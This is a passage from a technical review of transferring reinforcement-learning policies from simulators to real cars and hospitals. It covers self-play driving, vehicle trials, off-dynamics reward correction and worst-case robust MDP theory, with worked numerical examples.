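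Violations at stop signs were a similar mix of harmless and dangerous. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and the group had treated both as give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 recorded violations, the car did not need to yield to anyone. In another 24% it yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The group then tested the Transformer on simulated streets of Tartu. In 63 scenarios, one copy of the policy drove a car approaching a junction or roundabout on the main road, and another drove a car coming from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, only one outcome changed. The copies had their own convention for who went first, and it would be dangerous for a car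 on a side road to rely on it when the other driver is human.

At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies are not ready for real traffic, and suggest larger models, more precise rewards and some human driving data.

### Carrying self-play to cameras

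A real car must locate other vehicles, usually with cameras. Self-play on images is slow, so several projects in 2026 trained driving and perception separately. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a small teacher policy by self-play on exact positions. A camera-based student then controlled every vehicle in a simple rendered world of boxes, while the teacher supplied the correct plan for each situation the student reached. This is DAgger with a program as the expert, so the student can make its mistakes in simulation instead of in a real car. Finally, they adapted the student's image processing to real photographs and left its planning unchanged.

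They compared the result with imitation of human drivers on NAVSIM-v2, a successor to the NAVSIM benchmark. In the first stage, the car starts from recorded positions. The second stage tests recovery by moving the car to positions the human driver did not reach. One model produces a single plan, and the other chooses among 64 plans.

| Model and training | Recorded positions | Displaced positions |
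|---|---|---|
| One plan, imitation | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| One plan, self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| 64 plans, imitation | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| 64 plans, self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 |

The imitation version did better than the self-play version where a human had driven but worse elsewhere, as the theory of compounding error would predict. In one illustrated case where both started near the edge of the road, the self-play version slowed down and steered back towards its lane, while the imitation version turned too little and left the road.

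But the imitator with 64 plans beat self-play in both stages, scoring 84.2 and 64.6, when its training included simulated recovery examples. Those examples were selected partly for high scores on this benchmark, which gave the imitator an advantage. Even so, much of imitation's weakness seems to come from missing recovery examples, which developers can add.

On HUGSIM, a benchmark of reconstructed scenes that respond to the car's movements, the single-plan model scored 18.6 when it copied the teacher's driving, 30.1 when the teacher corrected it in situations its own driving had led to, and 33.2 when it also controlled the surrounding traffic (self-play). Most of the gain therefore came from training in situations the model had reached itself, and a smaller part came from self-play.

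In HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the 64-plan imitator scored 32.5 and the self-play version 21.6. The imitator tended to drive fast and sometimes outran those vehicles, while the self-play version yielded and got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, the imitator's collisions happened at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version.

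Adding cameras need not reduce performance much. Xiong and colleagues also trained a student to match a self-play teacher, and it scored 0.49 on their set of HUGSIM scenarios, compared with 0.52 for the teacher. These scenarios came from different places and camera systems than the student's training images.

Unlike a recording, a simulated teacher can also show what to do when the car has a different destination. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the same camera model on three sets of examples in *DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi. The model scored 93.9 on the original NAVSIM when trained on human driving and 93.6 when trained on a reinforcement learning teacher's driving. When the teacher also demonstrated driving to other destinations from the same starting points, the score rose to 94.4.

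### Mixing reinforcement and imitation learning

In RAD, Gao and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human drivers, then alternated between reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes and further imitation. They tested five ratios of reinforcement learning to imitation on 337 scenes held back from training.

| Reinforcement to imitation steps | Share of scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human's path, compared with imitation only |
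|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | – |
| 2:1 | 13.7% | +15% |
| 4:1 | 8.9% | +8% |
| 8:1 | 12.5% | +36% |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% | +45% |

The mixture with four reinforcement steps for each imitation step had the fewest collisions and stayed fairly close to human driving. The exact ratio is less certain than the benefit of mixing. With 337 scenes, 8.9% is about 30 collisions and 12.5% is about 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Gao and colleagues also chose the best ratio on the same scenes they used to report the final result, which probably makes that result look slightly better than it is. The drop from 77 collisions with imitation alone is much too large to be explained by chance or by how the ratio was chosen, although it was measured in traffic that only replays a recording.

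### Tests on real vehicles

Tests on full-size vehicles have shown that transfer is possible, but mostly in narrow conditions. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA and installed it on a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no further training on real roads. In CARLA, the policy had received a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. On the van, software built a similar map from one front camera, and another program converted the policy's outputs into commands suited to the van. Calibration took about 30 minutes.

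The van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and handled stop signs. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Three kinds of situation are far too few to estimate how often the van would fail in ordinary traffic.

Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, separated the policy from real vehicle physics. The policy drives a virtual car with simple physics, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow it a tenth of a second behind. The virtual car waits if the real car falls too far back and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

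They tested this on a closed, paved track 1.9 kilometres long, at up to about 40 kilometres an hour. The car had to repeat a path that a person had just driven, and it made no decisions about other traffic. The real car deviated from the virtual car's line by 2.9 centimetres on average and 18.5 centimetres at most.

Steinecker and colleagues expect the method to cope with changes in tyres, road friction and weather, but they did not vary these in the test. They acknowledge that the method may fail in a skid. By the rule of three, 1.9 kilometres without a failure rules out only rates above about 1.6 failures per kilometre.

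*Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning* (Song, 2026) describes moving a camera-based policy from a simulator to a full-size off-road vehicle without retraining. Song describes this as the first use of reinforcement learning on such a vehicle. Song reports only simulation results for later improvements to the policy and for a version that drives between trees.

Xiaomi has taken this approach furthest in ordinary traffic. *DriveZero* reports that the company used a small fleet to validate a policy trained with self-play and extensive domain randomisation, and demonstrated the policy on a crowded city road. The paper doesn't give the fleet's distance driven, number of interventions or collision rate, so nobody outside Xiaomi can compare the policy with human drivers.

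### Why a policy finds the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the highest return in training. If the simulator wrongly assigns a high return to a dangerous action, the trained policy is likely to repeat that action.

Suppose, in the earlier merging example, that every simulated driver brakes for a merging car but one real driver in ten does not. A patient merge is worth 0.8 in both settings. Cutting in is worth 1 if the other driver brakes and −10 if they do not. Cutting in is therefore the better choice in the simulator, but on the road its average value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is worse than a patient merge.

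An engineer who compared the simulator with recordings of human drivers might miss the error. If people cut in on one merge in a thousand, and one driver in ten does not brake in response, the simulator would predict the wrong reaction on only one recorded merge in ten thousand. The trained policy would cut in every time, so it would meet a driver who did not brake on one merge in ten. High accuracy on recorded human driving is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate for a new policy.

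More training can make the problem worse, because it gives the policy more chances to find such errors. The Tartu policy found its route around the stop line in the same way, although the mistake there was in the reward. RAD's imitation steps offer some protection by discouraging actions that human drivers rarely take. Developers can also look for actions that the policy takes often but people rarely take, and check the simulator's predictions for those first. They can test the policy in simulation too, but a test in the simulator used for training would repeat the same errors.

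### What randomisation does not cover

Randomisation would solve the merging problem if the developer varied how often other drivers brake. If that rate were drawn uniformly from 80% to 100%, cutting in would average −0.1 in training too, and the policy would learn to merge patiently. Varying tyre grip and vehicle size would not help, because every simulated driver would still brake.

Varying a property may also fail to cover its most important effect. Sisask and colleagues drew each vehicle's friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3. Even the lowest value allows braking at 6.9 metres per second squared, but their policy could brake at no more than about 4.4, even with the highest acceleration gain, so friction never lengthened a stop in a straight line. A full-strength stop from 50 kilometres an hour took 22 to 27 metres in every training episode. In Tartu, which has icy winters, the same stop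 would take about 49 metres on an icy road with a coefficient of 0.2.

In medicine, a simulator may include random sensor errors but omit errors that persist across many readings. When someone sleeps on a glucose sensor, the pressure can make it read falsely low until they move. Suppose a developer trains an insulin policy with independent random sensor errors that have a standard deviation of up to 15 mg/dl. Even at 15 mg/dl, an error of −40 mg/dl or worse would occur on about one reading in 260. The probability of twelve such errors in a row, which is an hour of readings at five-minute intervals, would be about one in $10^{29}$. The policy would almost certainly never encounter this in training, and on a real night it could withhold insulin from a patient who needed it.

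## Correcting plentiful data with a little data from the place of use

A developer with some records from the target domain can use them to estimate how it differs from the source, but those records may be too few to train a policy on their own. A hospital might have records from 200 of its own patients and 20,000 from elsewhere. A car company might have an hour of recorded braking on wet roads and years of simulated driving. Researchers call methods for combining source and target data off-dynamics or cross-domain reinforcement learning. Most of these methods assume that the domains share states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their dynamics.

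### Turning a difference in dynamics into a penalty

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy in the source domain but change its reward, so that it loses reward for transitions that are more common there than in the target domain. They start from the sequences of states and actions, $\tau$, that they would like to see in the target domain, and give more weight to sequences that earn more reward:

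$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_1)\prod_t p_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

A policy $\pi$ that practises in the source domain produces sequences with these probabilities:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Training should bring $q$ as close as possible to $p$. Eysenbach and colleagues measure the gap as the average of $\log q-\log p$ over the policy's own sequences, which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The starting-state terms cancel, so minimising the gap is the same as maximising:

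$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\text{source}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\Delta r_t-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \Delta r_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

The term $\Delta r$ is the reward correction, and the last term encourages variety in the policy's actions.

Suppose a car that brakes late stops within 30 metres with probability 0.6 in the simulator and 0.1 on a wet road. The reward correction is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79 when the car stops in time and ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ +0.81 when it doesn't, although the usual crash penalty still applies. The average correction for braking late in the simulator is therefore 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ −0.75. If braking early stops the car in time with probability 0.95 in the simulator and 0.9 on the road, its average correction is only −0.02. With these corrections, the policy will learn to brake early unless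 the average simulator reward for braking late is at least 0.73 higher.

### Estimating the penalty with two classifiers

Calculating the correction directly would require a model of the dynamics in each domain, which is hard to learn when a state has dozens of measurements. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train two classifiers to guess which domain a record came from. One receives the state, the action and the next state, while the other receives only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule, the correction is the difference between their log-odds:

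$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a)}$$

Suppose 600 of the developer's 1,000 late-braking records from the simulator show a stop within 30 metres, as do 10 of the 100 from the wet road. Among the records that show such a stop, the odds that one came from the road are 10 to 600, or 1 to 60. Among all the late-braking records, they are 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1/6, and its logarithm is −1.8, as before. The first classifier alone would give −4.1, mostly because road records are scarce. In the paper's tests, a version with only the first classifier did considerably worse.

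The tests used simulated robots. Some had a joint that worked in the source domain but not in the target domain, and one faced an obstacle only in the target domain. On three of the four tasks, the method matched or beat a policy trained entirely in the target domain, using a fifth to a tenth as much experience from that domain. Continuing to train the source policy in the target domain did equally well on two tasks.

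In one run, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the correction but left it out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps. The correction became steadily more negative, which suggests that the policy was learning to rely on the joint that would not work in the target domain. After they added it to the reward, the correction rose to about zero. A developer could also record the correction to check whether a policy is exploiting a simulator's errors.

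The original method also runs the unfinished policy in the target domain for about one step in ten, which on a hospital ward would mean experimenting on patients. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, describe DARA, a 2022 version that learns only from existing records. In their tests, they multiplied DARA's correction by 0.1 and limited its size.

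### Why a corrected reward can still favour the wrong action

A penalty that is too small can leave the policy's choice unchanged, as in the earlier insulin example. At the second hospital, 4 units cause hypoglycaemia in three patients in ten, compared with one in ten at the first. The average correction is 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.116, and this penalty lowers the dose's value from −0.316 to −0.432. Two units have a value of −0.471 and need no correction, so the policy still chooses 4 units, the worse dose at that hospital. The penalty would have to be about 1.3 times as large to change the choice.

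The correction also penalizes actions that work better in the target domain than in the source domain. Suppose one drug helps 30% of patients at the source hospital and 60% at the target hospital, while another helps 40% at both. If each recovery earns a reward of 1, the first drug scores 0.30 minus an average penalty of 0.18, or 0.12. The second scores 0.40, so the policy chooses it, even though the first would help more of the target hospital's patients. The method is therefore best suited to problems with several good solutions, some of which fail in the target domain. Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

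Reweighting the records would solve both problems in principle. If each recorded case of hypoglycaemia counted three times and every other outcome 0.78 times, the value of 4 units would be −0.52, which is correct for the second hospital. But a few records can receive very large weights, which makes training unstable. Eysenbach and colleagues got poor results from reweighting. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) also got poor results in many of their tests for *ODRL*, a benchmark for these methods.

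### Filtering, cautious updates and generated data

Another approach is to discard source records that do not fit the target domain. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group records with similar next states into clusters and train a classifier in each cluster to distinguish source records from target records. They keep more source records from clusters where the two are hard to tell apart. If a simulator is accurate on straight dry roads but wrong on wet bends, this method could keep most of the records from straight dry roads.

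Similar transitions can still lead to different results later. Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two robots that lift a leg in the same way, after which the one with the heavier upper body falls over. They compare values instead of movements. For each source record, a model of the target domain predicts the reward and next state, and the method calculates the mismatch:

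$$m=\big|\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s'))\,\big|$$

Each record is weighted in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its mismatch, so a record with a mismatch of 0.1 counts almost seven times as much as one with a mismatch of 2. Liu and Long learn $V$ from target records alone, which keeps source errors out of $V$ but makes it unreliable when there are very few target records.

Qiao and colleagues change the Bellman update. They train seven models of the dynamics on the target records and use the ordinary update for those records. For each source record, every model predicts the next state, and the update reduces the value of the recorded next state towards the lowest value among the seven predicted states. Suppose a source record shows 4 units of insulin followed by a reading in the target range, which has a value of 0.3, and one of the seven models predicts hypoglycaemia, which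 has a value of −1.2. With the reduction at full strength, the update uses −1.2, and at half strength it uses −0.45.

Correction and filtering can only use what the source records contain. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates new sequences instead. The method trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, on source sequences, then steers it towards sequences that earn high reward and fit the target dynamics. Generating a whole sequence at once should avoid the errors that build up when a model predicts one step at a time. However, the steering uses the same two classifiers as the reward correction, so it also needs enough target data to train them.

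Two papers from November 2026 propose alternatives to judging transitions one at a time. *RIFT* (2026) transfers the difference between low-reward and high-reward behaviour instead of the source transitions. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses real data to remove the bias from simulated data. In the simplest form of this idea, a developer whose simulator predicts an average stopping distance of 28 metres would compare the simulator with the real car on a sample of stops. If the real car needed 6 metres more on average, the corrected estimate would be 34 metres.

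### Results on simulated robots

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulated walking robots, where the domains differ in a joint, a limb, friction or gravity. Qiao and colleagues used four such robots, each with about a million source transitions and a tenth of the standard target dataset. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert policy, and each figure below is an average over 16 pairs of datasets. All three methods build on implicit Q-learning, which never has to estimate the value of an action that isn't in the data.

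| Difference between domains | Merged data, no correction | Reward correction (DARA) | Dual-robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints | 57.8 | 57.7 | 69.1 |
| Changed body shape | 61.4 | 61.3 | 72.9 |
| Restricted joints, with records of different quality | 67.4 | not tested | 80.6 |

The dual-robust method was clearly better on average, but half of the results in the last row also appear in the first. It also used settings chosen separately for each dataset, and a hospital could not find the best settings by trying policies on patients. The reward correction did no better than merging the data and ignoring the difference.

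Xia and colleagues report total scores 15.5% higher than the strongest earlier methods under changes in gravity and friction, and 32.7% higher under changes in body shape. The gains were uneven. For one robot under five times normal gravity, their method scored 71 and the next best 40, but under twice normal gravity it scored 28, compared with 31 for plain implicit Q-learning on the merged data.

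Lyu and colleagues found that no method was best across all the changes they tested, and that training on merged data often did well. None of the methods earned a meaningful score when the target domain was a maze with a different layout. A policy's performance in the source domain poorly predicted its performance in the target domain, so developers can't rely on simulator scores to choose between methods.

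### When correction fails

The reward correction assumes that anything that can happen in the target domain can also happen in the source domain. If a car that brakes late always stops in time in the simulator, but only 10% of the time on real roads, where it can skid, the correction for stopping is ln 0.1, or −2.3. This discourages late braking, but the policy gets no practice at recovering from a skid because the simulator contains none. The obstacle test broke the correction's assumption, but Eysenbach and colleagues' method still succeeded, probably because the robot only had to avoid the obstacle. They suggest adding noise to a simulator whose results are too predictable.

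Too few target records make the correction unreliable. With only ten late-braking records from the wet road, there is a 35% chance that none shows a successful stop, in which case the estimated penalty would be infinite. With 100 records, the estimate would typically fall between −1.5 and −2.1. Getting the estimate within 0.3 of the true value with 95% confidence would take about 380 records. Classifiers can share information between similar situations, but they can also memorise a small dataset. Eysenbach and colleagues added noise to their classifiers' inputs to prevent this, and found that too little or too much noise gave poor results.

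A policy trained on too little target data can also be fragile after release. Qiao and colleagues trained a hopping robot with an earlier filtering method and then slightly changed its body shape. The policy's score fell by 22% when it had learned from the full target dataset, and by 67% when it had learned from a tenth of it.

Unrecorded variables can make two hospitals seem to differ when their treatments work equally well. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, clinicians gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and 33% of treated patients died. If another hospital with the same kinds of patients gave the drug to half of them, regardless of how ill they looked, only 22.5% of treated patients would die. The classifiers would treat this gap as a difference in dynamics, although it comes entirely from the clinicians' choices. Liao and colleagues show that when the effects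 of actions differ between domains, the best policy in the source domain generally does not transfer without further assumptions about what the domains share.

At worst, source data can make a policy worse than it would have been without them, which researchers call negative transfer. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tested this risk in a small game about crossing a frozen lake. Three source versions of the game differed from the target version by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 in total variation distance, the share of outcome probability that has to move to make two domains match. (The distance in the late-braking example is 0.5.) A cautious rule that relied on the most informative source avoided negative transfer.

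*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, source data cannot reduce the amount of target data a learner needs, even if the two domains are similar. Without prior information about how the domains differ, the learner still has to search the target domain to find the difference. The paper shows that source data can help if the learner has some of this information in advance, such as the size of the shift.

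### Evidence from hospitals and vehicles

*Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test based on 20,943 intensive care admissions from one Boston hospital, with women as the source domain and men as the target. The researchers fitted a simulator to each group's records and used the simulators to generate 10,000 source patients and 100 to 500 target patients. Each simulator had three measurements per state, nine combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs, and five decisions per patient. The policy trained on both groups earned substantially more reward than one trained on the target patients alone.

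This is weak evidence for correction. The test did not include a policy trained on the source patients alone, so the benefit may have come simply from having more data. The combined policy scored almost the same with 100 target patients as with 500. The researchers conclude that a small target sample is enough, but the two groups may have been so similar that there was little to correct. The generated target patients also received treatments at random, which no hospital could do with real patients.

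In the real-vehicle tests described earlier, Huang and colleagues and Steinecker and colleagues dealt with the difference in dynamics when converting the policy's outputs into vehicle commands, without correcting any training data. Engineers can measure how a vehicle responds to commands, but neither approach would correct errors in how a simulator models other drivers.

### Choosing whether to correct, retrain or refuse

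The evidence supports a cautious rule, which a developer can apply in this order:

1. Refuse to transfer if the target records contain few examples of the actions on which the candidate policies disagree, or if clinicians or engineers suspect an important unrecorded difference. Keep current practice and collect more data. A test driver could record 380 late stops on a closed wet track within days, so a car company should seldom need to guess. A hospital may have to wait for years.
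2. Retrain on the target records alone if there are enough of them. To find out, train with and without the source data and compare the estimated results on target records held back from training. If the source data bring no clear improvement, leave them out. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning* also recommends dropping source data once there are enough target data.
3. Correct the source data only if the target records cover the disputed actions but are too few for training. The corrected policy should do better on the held-back records than both a policy trained on the target records alone and one trained on the merged data. If it beats only the first, use the merged data without correction. If it beats neither, use whichever of the two did better.

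Whichever policy the developer chooses, the hospital still has to check it on its own patients before use, because good results on held-back records are only estimates.

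## Training for the worst case within a set of possible environments

Correcting source data requires enough target records to estimate how the two domains differ. Without those records, a developer can still define a set of environments the policy might face and train it to do as well as possible in the worst of them. This approach is called robust reinforcement learning, and its guarantee holds only if the real environment is in that set.

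### Calculating the worst case

A robust Markov decision process has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary one, but a whole set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics. This is the uncertainty set. Over $H$ steps, the developer looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]$$

Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary, who knows the policy and picks the dynamics that hurt it most.

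The set needs a limit, or the adversary could make every action fatal. A common choice allows any next-state probabilities within a total variation distance $\rho$, called the radius, of those in training:

$$\mathcal P_\rho(s,a)=\Big\{\tilde P:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde P(s')-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\rho\Big\}$$

In words, the adversary may move a share $\rho$ of the probability from some outcomes to others. The most harmful move takes it from the best outcomes and gives it to the worst. Lu and colleagues prove a formula for the result, which is equivalent to:

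$$\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P_\rho(s,a)}\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P}\big[\min(V,\eta)\big]-\rho\,(\eta-\min V)\Big\}$$

Here $\eta$ ranges from the lowest value of any state to the highest. If $\rho$ is smaller than the probability of the best outcome, the right choice of $\eta$ is the value of that outcome, and the worst case is the ordinary average minus $\rho$ times the gap between the best and worst values. If $\rho$ is larger, $\eta$ drops to the value of a worse outcome. The average on the right uses only the training dynamics, so the developer doesn't have to search through the other environments.

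Suppose recovery is worth 1, a stable condition 0.6 and death 0, and a hospital is choosing between two treatments.

| | Recovery | Stable | Death | Average value | Worst case, same radius | Worst case, radius set by the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.79 ($\rho$ = 0.1) | 0.74 ($\rho$ = 0.15) |
| Treatment B | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.76 ($\rho$ = 0.1) | 0.84 ($\rho$ = 0.02) |

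With a radius of 0.1 for both treatments, the adversary turns ten recoveries in every hundred patients into deaths. Both treatments lose 0.1, so A stays ahead, and no other shared radius would put B ahead. But if clinicians rarely gave A and often gave B, the developer has reason to use a larger radius for A. B ranks higher once A's radius exceeds B's by more than 0.03. With radii chosen this way, worst-case training has an effect similar to that of conservative offline methods, which also lower the estimated value of rarely recorded actions.

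### A separate adversary for every state and action

A policy makes many decisions, so the developer also has to say how the adversary's choices in different states relate to each other. Most methods assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The Bellman equation then needs only one change, a minimum over next-state probabilities:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P_\rho(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde P}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

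A program can solve this robust Bellman equation backwards from the last step, using the formula above at each state and action. Without structure of this kind, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this holds even for convex sets. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case return of a single given policy is NP-hard.

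Rectangularity can also make the adversary far too strong. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, the first of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. After either state, the system returns to the start and the agent chooses again.

In a simple example, one of two actions leads to a good state, and the set contains one environment for each possibility. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability every time. A better policy chooses at random once, observes the result, and from then on uses the action that leads to the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy guarantees a return of 2.4 and the second 4.3. But a rectangular set that contains both environments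 also contains one in which both actions fail, so the best guarantee falls to 0. This is like a doctor who knows that a patient will respond to one of two drugs but plans for neither to work, and so sees no value in trying one and learning from the result.

### Why practice in one environment may not teach robustness

To solve the robust Bellman equation, a program needs to know the training dynamics in every state to which the adversary might send the policy. Most earlier theory assumed that the learner could sample any state on request or had records that covered them all. Lu and colleagues instead studied a learner that can only act in the training environment, for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, starting each time from the same state $s_1$. They measured its regret, the total shortfall of the policies it tried:

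$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{\star}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big]$$

Both values are worst-case returns, $V^{\star}$ for the best possible policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ for the one used in episode $k$. If a learner is improving towards the best policy, its regret grows more slowly than $K$, and its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Lu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this on every problem, because for each algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times $\rho HK$.

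The proof uses the earlier example, in which training never reaches the bad state and an adversary moves probability $\rho$ to it from the good state. With the earlier numbers, a learner that guesses the wrong action loses 0.04 per episode, so one that guesses at random loses 0.02 on average, or 20,000 over a million episodes. The factor $H$ comes from similar problems with longer episodes.

### Making failure worth zero

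To make learning possible, Lu and colleagues then assume that the lowest worst-case value across all states is zero, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A simple way to satisfy this assumption is to include a fail state, which earns no reward and which the agent cannot leave under the training dynamics. Death in a treatment model and a wreck in a driving model are both fail states. The bad state in the example is not, because the right action there can lead back to the good state.

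Under this assumption, the adversary can do no worse than send probability $\rho$ straight to a state worth zero. The worst-case average becomes:

$$(1-\rho)\ \min_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V]\qquad\text{where}\quad \tilde P(s')\le\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{1-\rho}\ \text{ for every } s'$$

The remaining minimum can make a known outcome only slightly more likely, and an outcome with zero probability in training stays at zero. For treatment A with $\rho=0.1$, deaths can rise from 5% to 5.6% and stable outcomes from 15% to 16.7%. The average is then 0.878, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.79, as before.

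The learner now needs information only about states that training can reach. Lu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the training dynamics by counting transitions, solves the robust Bellman equation with a bonus for rarely tried actions, runs the resulting policy for an episode, and repeats. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best guaranteed return after a number of episodes of order:

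$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose an insulin model has 24 hourly decisions, 100 patient states and 11 doses, and the developer wants to be within 0.4 of the best guaranteed total, out of a possible 24. With $\rho=0.1$, the formula gives about 40 million episodes. A fast simulator could generate that many, which is more than any hospital could supply. A policy like GLUCOSE, which uses more than 70 measurements in each state, would have far more than 100 states.

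For ordinary reinforcement learning ($\rho=0$), the same formula gives 95 million. A larger radius makes learning easier because the factor $1-\rho$ applies at every step, like an extra discount. At $\rho=0.1$, a reward ten steps away counts for only 35% of its value, so learning requires less information about the distant future, but this does not make the policy any safer.

### What the zero means in a car or on a ward

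Under this assumption, the learner does not need to know how to act in an unseen state. If the two-state example also included death, the adversary would shift probability to death instead of to the bad state. The regret bound would then no longer apply, even though the learner would know no more about the bad state than before.

Suppose a simulator contains no skids, but 10% of real trips include one. Steering correctly avoids a crash in 80% of skids, while braking hard avoids one in only 30%. A policy that steers will crash in a skid on 2% of trips, and one that brakes on 7%. With $\rho=0.1$ at the moment when a skid can begin, the worst case counts every skid as a crash, so both policies get the same guarantee of at most 10 extra crashes per 100 trips. The guarantee is correct, but nothing in training favours steering over braking, so the policy's behaviour in a skid is arbitrary.

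The developer also decides which states have a value of zero. Hypoglycaemia is treatable, so it has a value above zero in a model where patients can recover from it. If every simulated episode ended at the first dangerous reading, hypoglycaemia would have a value of zero and the assumption would hold, but the policy would get no training in treating it.

Lu and colleagues do something similar for stock control. They treat all order backlogs beyond a threshold as a single state with no reward and no exit, which stands for exceptional conditions the model leaves out. Doing the same in a hospital or a car is reasonable only if a clinician or a separate safety system takes over in that state.

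### Extensions since 2025

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why fail states work. With a total-variation set, the worst-case dynamics can make only fail states more likely than they were in training. Other states that were rare in training therefore stay rare, and the choice of action makes no difference in a fail state.

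In place of the assumption, He and colleagues use the largest ratio, across states, of how often a state is visited in the worst-case environment to how often it is visited in training. The number of episodes their algorithm needs is proportional to this ratio. If training reaches a state once in 10,000 episodes and the worst case reaches it once in 100, the ratio is at least 100. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence, and that if the ratio has no limit, learning can become exponentially harder as the number of actions grows. A developer can rarely calculate the ratio in advance, but deliberately starting some simulator episodes in rare states should reduce it.

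*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) does without fail states by measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the sum of $(\tilde P-P)^2/P$ over the outcomes. Both become infinite if $\tilde P$ gives any probability to an outcome that training never produces, so the set excludes such outcomes at any radius. For $\chi^2$ sets, the number of samples the algorithm needs matches the theoretical minimum apart from logarithmic factors. For KL sets, the upper bound on the number of samples contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $H = 5$ and too large to be useful for a day of hourly doses ($H = 24$).

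The remark by Ghosh et al. that rarely visited states cause no trouble with these sets is too strong for KL sets, since their own bound grows as the smallest relevant probability shrinks. He et al. constructed exponentially hard cases for both divergences, but KL sets admit such cases far more easily than $\chi^2$ sets. To raise a one-in-a-million outcome to one in ten in a single step, the adversary needs a KL radius of only about 1.1 but a $\chi^2$ radius of about 10,000. Rare states may therefore matter much less when the $\chi^2$ radius is modest.

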